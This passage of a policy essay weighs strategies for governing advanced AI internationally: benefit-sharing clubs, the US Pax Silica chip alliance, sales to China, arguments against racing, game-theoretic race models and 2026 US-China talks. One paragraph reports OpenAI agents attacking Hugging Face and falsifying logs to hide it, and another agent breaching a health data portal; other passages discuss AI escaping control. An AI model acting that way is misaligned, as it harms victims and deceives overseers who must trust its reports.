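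The founders would still keep most of the power. The United States would have 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, the founders would have 67 per cent of the votes, just enough to meet the first requirement. Rejecting a country that is willing to pay and follow the rules would be one of these major decisions, so a country could meet both conditions and still be refused entry.

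### When joining pays

A state will join only if it trusts such an offer enough. Suppose it values the club's benefits at 10, would lose 4 by restraining itself as promised, and could get 5 by staying outside, perhaps from a Chinese offer. If it trusts the club completely, joining is worth 10 − 4 = 6, which is more than 5, so it joins.

Now suppose the state is sure to give up the 4 but expects the benefits only with probability p. Joining is then worth 10p − 4 on average, which is at least the 5 it gets from staying out only if p is at least 0.9. A state that saw a one-in-five chance of a broken promise would stay out, even though it would gain by joining if the others kept their word. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, expect recipients to be sceptical of such promises because most rich countries miss the UN's target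 for foreign aid.

The club could offer more benefits. If they were worth 12, p would need to be only 0.75. The club could also make staying outside less attractive. If the value of the alternative fell from 5 to 3, p would need to be 0.7, but the state would then be joining because its alternative had become worse. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could worsen the alternative on purpose, by restricting technology that would have spread anyway and then easing the restrictions in return for concessions.

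Delivering the benefits in instalments would help more. Suppose the same losses and gains are spread evenly over ten years, and the state can leave after the first year if nothing has arrived. If the promise is broken, the state would lose 0.4 in that year and could still gain 4.5 outside the club over the other nine. If p is the probability that the promise is kept, joining makes sense when 6p + 4.1(1 − p) is at least 5, which requires p to be at least about 0.47.

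This works only if leaving is easy, and a club worried about a sudden race may want to make it hard. Under MIRI's agreement, a departing state would have to help neutralise its large chip clusters over 12 months. That protects everyone else, but it makes joining riskier for a state that doubts the club's promises.

Some states would refuse even an offer they fully trusted, because they could gain more outside the club. The major powers may be among them. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The club's benefits are more likely to win over countries that could not build frontier AI anyway, since they give up little by promising not to build it. Their cooperation still has some value, because they could otherwise host data centres for states that do want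 to build it.

### Benefits that a defector cannot use

O'Keefe also identifies a problem with the benefits themselves. They must be generous enough to attract members, but they must not help a state that takes them and then breaks its promises. A country that received chips and model weights could leave the club and use them to build the systems it had promised not to build. The types of benefit differ in how much a defector could keep:

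| Benefit | What a defector keeps | How quickly the club can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models on the developer's servers | Work already done with them | At once |
| Cloud computing | Anything it has already trained and copied | At once |
| Chips | The chips, until they wear out or become obsolete | Slowly, by refusing to sell new ones |
| Model weights | A permanent copy | Never |
| Training for engineers | Their skills | Never, once trained |
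| Cash | Whatever it has bought | At the next payment |

Services are therefore safer to share than chips or weights. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends offering useful AI applications so that fewer countries want their own frontier computing. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States give allies monitored access to its best private models if they take domestic steps against proliferation.

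But if the club can withdraw a benefit at once, it can also threaten to do so. A country that ran its hospitals on American models would depend on whoever controlled the servers. Dennis and colleagues point out that a supplier who backed out could leave such a country more vulnerable than it was before the deal. In the worked example, a country that feared this would assign a lower p. Handing over chips or weights would reassure it, but would also give it more resources to use if it defected.

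Forethought tries to solve this by giving several countries some control over the project. Half of its computing power would be outside the United States, and all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, which could be used only if two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures would make it harder for the US government to seize the project, but countries that joined later would get neither kill switches nor weights.

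Another approach is to share benefits that recipients can keep but that do little to help them build frontier AI. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with basic digital infrastructure, since about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access. A country would have less reason to fear losing a cable already in the ground, and the cable would bring it little closer to a frontier model. Such infrastructure might be enough for a poor country with no plans to build one, but a richer state that wanted its own frontier systems would probably ask for chips.

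## The case for an American lead with partners chosen by alignment

The US government is willing to sell chips to such states. It asks them to use American technology, keep it away from China and contribute something to the supply chain, such as minerals, factories, energy or money. It does not ask them to hold elections or to promise never to build frontier AI. Supporters of this policy want the United States to lead, to spread its technology widely, and to choose partners by strategic trust and what they can supply, whatever their regime type.

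### The argument for spreading the American stack

The White House set out the policy in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The administration wanted American companies to export their full "stack" (chips, models, software, applications and technical standards) to every country "willing to join America's AI alliance". Officials warned that countries whose demand went unmet would turn to America's rivals. The plan also promised stricter enforcement of export controls against adversaries.

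Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, gave a fuller version of the argument in a January 2026 talk, which the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) transcribes. He said the United States had to win three races: its companies must make the best technology, their systems must become the world's default, and their supply chains must be secure. A shortage of minerals or chips, he argued, would slow data centre construction and eventually hold back the models too. He added that many chip companies had no idea where their minerals came from until China's export controls forced them to find out.

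Market share matters because customers attract more customers. Developers who learn Nvidia's programming tools write software that runs best on Nvidia's chips, which gives the next buyer a reason to choose those chips. Sales also pay for research on the next generation of chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in May 2025 that the platform that won China would be positioned to lead globally, since half of the world's AI researchers worked there.

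Autocracies fit easily into this plan, because a mine or a power station is useful whoever governs the country. Helberg called the partners a "real coalition of capabilities", according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026). He told Jewish Insider, in *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026), that Israel and Qatar had agreed that "shared supply chains are more important than shared ideologies". A defender can also point out that refusing to sell to a monarchy does nothing to free its citizens if the monarchy buys from Huawei instead.

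This policy differs from the entente strategy in which partners it admits and what it requires of them. Amodei would require members to give up AI-powered repression, and O'Keefe's club would require safety rules for frontier models. According to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), Helberg said in June 2026 that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". His partners must protect the technology but remain free to use it on their own people.

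### From three tiers to separate deals

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the "diffusion rule", which was meant to set each country's access to advanced AI chips by sorting the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Canada, Japan and Taiwan, were in the first tier and could buy the chips almost freely. China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes were in the third and could buy practically none. Every other country was in the second and faced limits.

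The basic limit for a second-tier country was about 50,000 top-end chips in total up to 2027. A country could double this limit by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. A company that met strict security standards could apply for a separate allowance of up to 320,000 chips over two years. American cloud companies could place no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one second-tier country, and had to keep at least half of it in the United States.

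The Commerce Department assigned countries to tiers mainly by how well their governments could stop chips from leaking to China and how closely they worked with the United States, not by whether they were democracies. The second tier included 17 of the EU's 27 members, among them Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states, along with Switzerland, Israel and India. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) faced the same limits. Anthropic supported the rule and wanted it tightened, while Nvidia campaigned against it.

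On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". Democracies such as Poland and Switzerland had made much the same complaint. But the decision, announced while Trump was in Saudi Arabia, also removed the limits on the Gulf monarchies.

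During Trump's tour, Nvidia agreed to supply an initial 18,000 of its latest chips to Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. Trump and the UAE's president also announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42. The basic limit would have allowed 50,000 over three years, though approved companies could have exceeded it.

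Approvals came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. The UAE had also promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those it built at home. In effect, Washington had replaced a published limit with separate deals. This let it ask each country for something different, but gave other buyers less idea what to expect.

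### Who has joined Pax Silica

The administration then gave its partnerships a common framework, the Pax Silica Declaration on securing the supply chains behind AI. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed it on 12 December 2025. Qatar and the UAE followed in January 2026 and India in February. The UAE's minister of state, Saeed Al Hajeri, told The National that membership would speed up Emirati investments in the United States and confirm his country as a trusted partner.

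Nine more parties, including Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan, joined around the time of a summit in Washington that June. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August. The table sorts the 23 states listed in reports of the signings up to July, using the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index for 2024.

| Regime type, Democracy Index 2024 | Pax Silica members |
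|---|---|
| Full democracy | Australia, Costa Rica, Finland, Germany, Greece, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| Flawed democracy | Argentina, Chile, India, Israel, Italy, Panama, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, United States |
| Authoritarian regime | Kazakhstan, Qatar, United Arab Emirates |

By this index, 20 of the 23 countries are democracies of some kind, although other indices rate India and Singapore lower. Washington has therefore assembled a mostly democratic group without making democracy a condition. The two approaches differ on only a few states, but these include the Gulf monarchies, which can offer money and energy.

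The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June, and several member states have also signed individually. According to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence*, the EU agreed only after months of negotiation, in which eastern members asked for guarantees that they would receive AI chips. Those countries had been in the second tier of the diffusion rule.

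Canada had been in the first tier, but it was only a guest when the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* described the new alliance. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean's defence of the initiative written after the June summit, reports that critics still objected to Canada's exclusion. Taiwan has not signed the declaration but supports it through a joint statement with the United States.

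The declaration isn't binding and contains no shared export controls. At the June summit, 35 countries also signed a statement that the Japanese Foreign Ministry published as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The statement favours regulation that encourages innovation, and lists entrepreneurship, innovation and the rule of law as the signatories' shared values.

The policy survived the White House accord of 29 September 2026, in which Trump and six technology companies agreed to voluntary internal controls and outside audits. That accord covered how companies manage their own risks, not who may buy their chips. On 15 November, ten Pax Silica members signed a further declaration in San Francisco, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They agreed on a broad definition of the technologies they should protect, including materials and know-how as well as finished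 goods, and proposed five working groups.

The ten called themselves "aligned partners" and did not mention democracy. They included Qatar and the UAE, but not the EU or the Netherlands. The Dutch absence matters because restricting sales of ASML's machines is one of the strongest ways to slow China's chip industry. The US can still negotiate with the Dutch government separately, as it did over earlier controls, but this declaration did not commit the Dutch to anything.

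The funding is also uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not determine from public records how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent. Bean argues that partners will lose interest without visible benefits, and he found few concrete results by the summer beyond a training scheme and a planned system for checking cargo in Panama.

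### Selling chips to China

Trump also relaxed the rules for China. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, but in July it reversed the decision. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack" while keeping the best chips from them.

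In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. A Commerce Department rule in January 2026 allowed sales case by case. Sellers had to show that American customers would not face shortages, have the chips tested in the United States, and sell China no more than half the volume they sold to American customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

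Amodei rejects the reasoning behind these sales. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he compares them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. He thinks that who has the computing power matters more than who made the chips, because an American brand gives Washington little control over what a Chinese lab does with them. Defenders of the sales reply that China will get computing power anyway, and that the money and the developers should go to Nvidia rather than Huawei.

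Some evidence supports the defenders. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years, and that the controls had given Chinese companies the incentive to replace Nvidia's chips. He has an obvious commercial interest, but Chinese chipmakers did gain customers. If those customers write their software for Huawei's chips, American companies may struggle to win them back, and Huawei will have more money and experience to compete elsewhere.

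But Huawei could not make enough chips to replace Nvidia quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most or all of them for customers in China. According to published specifications, Nvidia's H200 also has about a third more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than the 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. So in the short term, H200 sales would add to China's computing power more than they would displace Huawei's chips.

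The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute is worth about 13 months of lead. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same, each adds a little over three months. By this rough estimate, sales large enough to double China's compute would reduce the advantage to eightfold and shorten the lead by about three months. That is a large loss when most estimates of the actual lead are between four and nine months.

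The addiction theory is also weak because it assumes that China is willing to become dependent on American chips, and Beijing's avoidance of the H200 suggests otherwise. The Chinese government can allow purchases while Chinese chips are scarce and stop them when Huawei catches up. Nvidia would then have helped Chinese labs through their most difficult years and gained little lasting influence.

### What sales to partners buy

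Sales to other countries are easier to defend, because they don't directly give a rival more computing power. Access to American technology has also changed a foreign company's behaviour. In 2023 and 2024, under American pressure, G42 began removing Huawei equipment and sold its investments in China, though it had once had close ties to Chinese technology companies. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in it. But at the time Washington required licences for the chips G42 wanted and could plausibly refuse them, so the case is better evidence for selling on conditions than for selling freely.

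Critics worry that chips in partner countries will end up serving China. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied in 2025 that a server rack is eight feet tall and weighs two tons, so an inspector can easily check that it is still there. The Supermicro prosecution suggests that the racks' size is not enough protection without inspections. Counting racks also does not show who is renting them, which the rental rules that Washington tightened in November 2026 address more directly.

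The United States can also come to depend on the Gulf. The more computing power American companies place there, the more they have to lose from a quarrel with the region's rulers or a war nearby. In 2026 the war with Iran halted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz for several weeks. Helberg concluded that ports, cables and other choke points had become part of the battlefield, but he also said the war made America's AI partnership with the UAE "even more meaningful".

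## The case that racing for a lead endangers everyone

Plans for an American or democratic lead assume that the leading country will be able to control the AI it builds. Max Tegmark, whose MIT group works on AI safety, thinks it probably won't. Tegmark (2024) makes this case in *The Hopium Wars*, a reply to Amodei's first essay on the entente strategy. If he is right, it makes little difference which country finishes first or whether it is a democracy.

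### Why both sides might lose

Tegmark thinks researchers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He expects that if the West races to build it, China almost certainly will too, and that both will cut corners on safety to win. He calls this a "suicide race" because both sides would lose massively if either built AGI, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

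Some researchers hope to control a system smarter than humans from outside, for example by proving mathematically what it can and can't do. Others try to give it goals that suit humanity and that it will keep as it improves itself. Tegmark thinks neither group is likely to succeed in time. He argues that most of what companies call alignment trains a language model not to say bad things, rather than not to want them. He also expects the first AGI to combine language models with memory, code and other tools, and says research on controlling such hybrids has barely begun.

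Events since then have supported part of this. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 falsified logs to try to hide the attack. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. So one of the leading developers could not reliably keep its agents within their limits, but that doesn't show the problem will still be unsolved when AGI arrives. Tegmark challenges doubters to publish a plan for controlling AGI, and the lack of one in 2024 is weak evidence about what researchers will know several years later.

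Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree with Tegmark that AI could escape human control but, as he says, they predict that they will keep control of theirs. They and Tegmark disagree about how likely they are to keep control and how much a race would change the odds.

### Controllable tools instead of AGI

Tegmark wants countries to build "tool AI", his term for AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. He thinks tools could provide almost everything people want from AI, including new medicines, safer roads and better teaching. Companies could sell any tool that met national safety standards, which would be stricter for more dangerous tools, as they already are for drugs and aircraft.

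Tegmark would not allow AGI until its developers could show quantitatively that it was safe. He bases this on the rules for jet engines, whose risk of failure must be below 0.0001 per cent per hour, and nuclear reactors, whose risk of meltdown must be below 0.0001 per cent per year. The standards would cover AGI's development as well as its sale, because uncontrollable AGI could do irreversible harm. Tegmark would accept waiting another couple of decades for AGI if necessary.

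The plan can begin without a treaty. He expects the United States and China each to adopt standards out of self-interest, because neither wants its own companies to lose control of AGI. They could then align their rules and press other countries to follow.

Engineers can estimate how often a jet engine fails because airlines have flown so many of them. Nobody has a comparable record for AGI, so a developer might never be able to estimate its failure rate, and a standard that required this estimate would in practice be a ban. A government that suspected its rival of ignoring the ban would be tempted to exempt its own military.

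Like O'Keefe's safety rules, Tegmark's plan does little to prevent the permanent dictatorship Amodei fears, because surveillance systems and armed drones are tools that a government controls. Tegmark counts today's military AI as tool AI.

### If the argument for racing is right

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) also argues against racing, but takes no position on how likely loss of control is. It starts from two beliefs held by supporters of a race. The first is that artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed human ability at nearly all mental tasks, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments know this and act rationally to survive.

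If that is true, a rational Chinese government would see an American ASI project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei's own phrases, such as "robust military superiority", give China and Russia clear reason to worry.

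They consider three situations in which a country could race without much risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what ASI means, but then it would have nobody to race against. It might keep the project secret, but a project that large would be very hard to hide. Or its rivals might believe they could still win, but then the race would be close and the country could lose.

They add that ASI could overturn the nuclear balance only if its abilities grew too fast for other states to respond, which would also leave its makers very little time to learn how to control it. If the United States won the race and did control its ASI, a small group would command a system that could defeat foreign armies, and they might also turn it on their own country and end its democracy.

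This argument applies only to people who expect ASI to be decisive in war. Someone who wants a modest lead for cyberdefence or trade can accept all of it, and Katzke and Futerman say a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to ASI. The argument applies much more directly to Aschenbrenner, and to Amodei's comparison of medieval swordsmen with US Marines.

Katzke and Futerman think the two governments face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each would rather hold back as long as the other does too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by racing no matter what the other does.

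Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while its rival races at 1. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 4p + (1 − p) on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is better if p is above a half, so inspections that made each side confident enough that the other would hold back could prevent a race. But if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is better whatever p is.

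Much therefore depends on whether a government would rather win than have nobody build ASI. If it expected the winner to lose control, it would prefer mutual restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. But a government confident of controlling ASI might prefer to win, in which case inspections alone wouldn't change its mind.

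Inspections could also be harder than Katzke and Futerman expect. They say an ASI project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy, conditions under which verification has worked in the past. But in 2026 the companies with the most capable models also sell AI to the public, so inspectors would have to find a dangerous project inside an ordinary business.

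Beliefs about the other side matter so much in a trust dilemma that talk of a race can help start one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, titled his 2026 book chapter on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race "The most dangerous fiction". American officials talk as if the race were real. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*.

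Some Chinese commentators reply in kind. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* reports that Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said China would never allow any country to dominate AI. Speeches like these are poor evidence of what either government is building. Bessent, for example, seems to have been addressing Americans who don't want data centres near their homes. But people in Beijing and Washington also hear these speeches, and may conclude that the other side will never hold back.

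### A model of corner-cutting

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how competition could make developers less careful. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

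A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, meaning each chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose.

The result depends on what the teams know about one another's capabilities. Suppose they know them all, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e. At that level the runner-up has no reason to take more risk, so the leader wins with safety Δ/e, or with full safety if Δ is at least e.

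If no team knows any capability, even its own, all n teams choose the same safety level, µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the bigger risks. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when there are two teams:

| What the teams know | e = 1, µ = 1 | e = 0.5, µ = 1 | e = 1, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 0% |
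| Their own capability | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% | 42% |

In the model, everyone is safer when there is less enmity (e) between teams, and when skill matters more and cutting corners gains a team less (a higher µ). Adding teams usually increases the danger. With e = 1 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent, even when the teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities.

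Armstrong and colleagues found, surprisingly, that the danger grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to skimp on safety. On this view, public estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models could do harm. But the researchers also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Governments could hardly verify a deal about AI without learning something about each other's systems.

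In the model, teams can't buy more capability, attack one another or make a deal, and they all feel the same enmity towards one another. It excludes governments that would rather have a disaster than see a rival win. It also assumes that enough precautions can eliminate the danger, which Tegmark denies for AGI. The model illustrates how careful people in a race could end up taking risks that none of them would take alone, but these simplifications mean its percentages are not forecasts.

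### When racing would be worth the risk

A government could accept that a race is dangerous and still think it worth running because it fears an autocratic victory more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an autocracy has a 20 per cent chance of gaining lasting dominance if the government doesn't race and a 5 per cent chance if it does. Suppose also that loss of control has a 10 per cent chance of happening if the government doesn't race, and that autocratic dominance would be 0.7 times as bad as loss of control.

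Without racing, the expected harm is 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.24. With racing, it is q + 0.7 × 0.05 = q + 0.035, where q is the new chance of losing control. Racing does less harm only if q is below 0.205, so the government can accept at most 10.5 percentage points of extra risk of losing control to cut the danger from autocracy by three-quarters.

The limit moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

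| Assumption changed | Racing pays if loss of control stays below |
|---|---|
| None | 20.5% |
| Autocratic dominance is as bad as loss of control | 25% |
| Autocratic dominance is only 0.3 times as bad | 14.5% |
| Racing cuts the chance of dominance only to 15% | 13.5% |
| The chance of dominance is 60% without racing and 15% with it | 41.5% |

The last row shows how two people could agree about the risk of losing control and still disagree about racing. A commenter on Tegmark's essay guessed that Amodei puts the chance of lasting authoritarianism at 50 to 75 per cent if nobody acts to prevent it. Someone who held that view would accept a much more dangerous race than someone who thought dictatorships usually collapse.

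The sum also leaves out some harms of racing. If racing added 3 percentage points to the chance of a great-power war half as bad as loss of control, the limit would fall from 20.5 to 19 per cent. If it also added 5 points to the chance of a lasting dictatorship inside the winning democracy, again weighted at 0.7, the limit would fall further, to 15.5 per cent.

Supporters of racing can dispute the 10 per cent figure. If China would carry on regardless and take fewer precautions, the chance of losing control might be 18 per cent even if America did not race. The limit would then rise to 28.5 per cent. Tegmark's case is therefore much stronger if American restraint leads China to hold back than if it leaves China to build AGI alone.

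The weight of 0.7 corresponds to enmity (e) in the race model, since both measure how bad a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. A higher value makes a government willing to accept more risk and leads it to take fewer safety precautions. In the version where everyone knows everyone's capability, a leader with an advantage of 0.5 has a 29 per cent chance of disaster if e is 0.7 and a 50 per cent chance if e is 1. The people with the strongest reason to race, those who most fear an autocratic victory, would therefore also race most dangerously.

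### Whether a large lead buys safety

Aschenbrenner and Amodei reply that a country well ahead of its rivals can slow down and make its systems safe. The race model partly supports them. With e = 0.5, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises the safety level to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20 per cent.

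But in the model, the lead that matters is the one over the next team, whichever country that team is in. The United States is some months ahead of China, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete closely with one another. If Google expects to lose customers to OpenAI next month, it gains little time from China being half a year behind. A national lead would improve safety only if the American companies stopped racing each other, which is why Amodei's proposal that they agree on limits matters.

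Increased enmity can also cancel out the benefit of a larger lead. If the leader doubles its advantage from 0.2 to 0.4 but raises enmity from 0.5 to 1 in doing so, its safety level stays at 0.4. Political scientists call the underlying problem a security dilemma. A state acts to make itself safer, its rival feels less safe and responds, and both can end up worse off. Washington may see chip controls as a way to gain time for safety work, while Beijing may see them as an attempt to keep China weak for good, especially when supporters of the controls also talk about military superiority.

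Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if any state tried to dominate AI alone, its rivals would try to sabotage the project. They might begin with cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres. The three writers call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage would deter states from seeking dominance, whereas Katzke and Futerman fear that it would start a war. Deterrence would work only if each side could notice a bid for dominance in time and knew roughly what would provoke an attack. Both are hard when progress comes from ordinary companies that release a slightly better model every few months. Taiwan's chip factories add to the danger, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns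 that a race could help turn a crisis there into war.

Wang later became Meta's chief AI officer. In November 2026 he wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If he is right, sabotage might stop one state from dominating the others, but somebody would still have to solve Tegmark's problem before anyone built such a system.

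A larger lead might therefore make an accident less likely and an attack more likely. As long as China thinks it can catch up, it has less reason to risk a war. On 8 September 2026, US security agencies said that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (the units of text that models process) from American models, potentially with their government's knowledge, The Straits Times reported. These accusations fit the argument, because a country copies a rival's models when it still hopes to compete. But we can infer little from them about how China would behave if it fell two years behind and had no prospect of recovering.

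### What the 2026 talks with China achieved

"We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," Bessent said, according to NDTV Profit. That is an argument for racing only if China would continue even if America paused. This is untested because neither government has offered a pause that the other could verify.

Bessent also led the American side in AI talks with China. In May 2026 he argued that the talks were possible "because we are in the lead" and doubted that they would be happening if China were that far ahead (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). The aims at that point were to set up a protocol on best practice and to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups.

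Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries held the first round of their AI dialogue in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. After President Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They couldn't agree on what to call the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese statement called it an AI dialogue.

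The incident channel could help even if the race continues. If an American AI agent escaped human control and attacked a Chinese hospital, a quick warning might stop Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war. But Paul Triolo, a China specialist, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share.

In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China also expected to share ways of testing advanced models before release. The plans included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, amid new friction over American chip restrictions. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions, but VOA found no mention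 of this in any written statement from the meeting. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. The agreements they had announced by then would require very little of either side. A country can tell a rival about a runaway agent without giving up any chips, models or research, so these agreements are weak evidence that China would accept the limits Amodei wants.

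They are also weak evidence for Bessent's theory that America's lead made the talks possible. The United States was also ahead in 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed for more than a year, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Something else must have changed by 2026. It may have been fear of the technology, since Anthropic had by then withheld Mythos from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it.

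Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. A wider lead might therefore help, but if China gave up hope of catching up, it would also have more reason to fear an agreement that locked in its position, as Salib argues, and more reason to consider sabotage. For a lead to make a deal easier, the United States would have to convince China that it would be safe in second place. Talk of an "eternal 1991" makes that harder, because it suggests that China should collapse as the Soviet Union did.

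## The case for inclusive institutions or a coalition of middle powers

A deal between Washington and Beijing would leave out about 190 other countries, whose people would share the dangers. Some critics of the entente therefore want institutions that include rivals and poorer countries from the start. Others want the middle powers (countries other than the United States and China with substantial economic or technical capacity) to form their own coalition, with or without American help.

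### Ryan's objection to a closed coalition

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei also proposed that governments test frontier models and block dangerous ones. Jordan Ryan welcomes that idea in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), a commentary for the Toda Peace Institute, but he objects to the international half of the plan, which begins with democracies and leaves universal membership for later.

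Ryan argues that the risks cross the coalition's borders. A biological weapon made with AI's help, or an AI that escaped control, would threaten people whatever their government's alliances. Inspectors therefore need access wherever the danger lies, including in countries whose governments the coalition distrusts. He also thinks governments are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Many developing countries are badly exposed because they have weak cyberdefences and hospitals with little spare capacity, yet Amodei's essay mentions them only as recipients of benefits.

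For now, the argument about inspection supports a smaller membership than the argument about consent does. An inspection system that covered only the United States and China would reach most of the danger. Adding a hundred countries without advanced labs would make the rules fairer but give inspectors little more to inspect. But if the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, an AI model that only two countries can build today will need an eighth as much compute in two years, and more countries could soon be able to build it.

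Ryan proposes four steps:

1. The UN General Assembly would open talks on verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability.
2. The states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting.
3. Negotiators would use the experience of arms control to design checks that work between rivals with little trust in each other.
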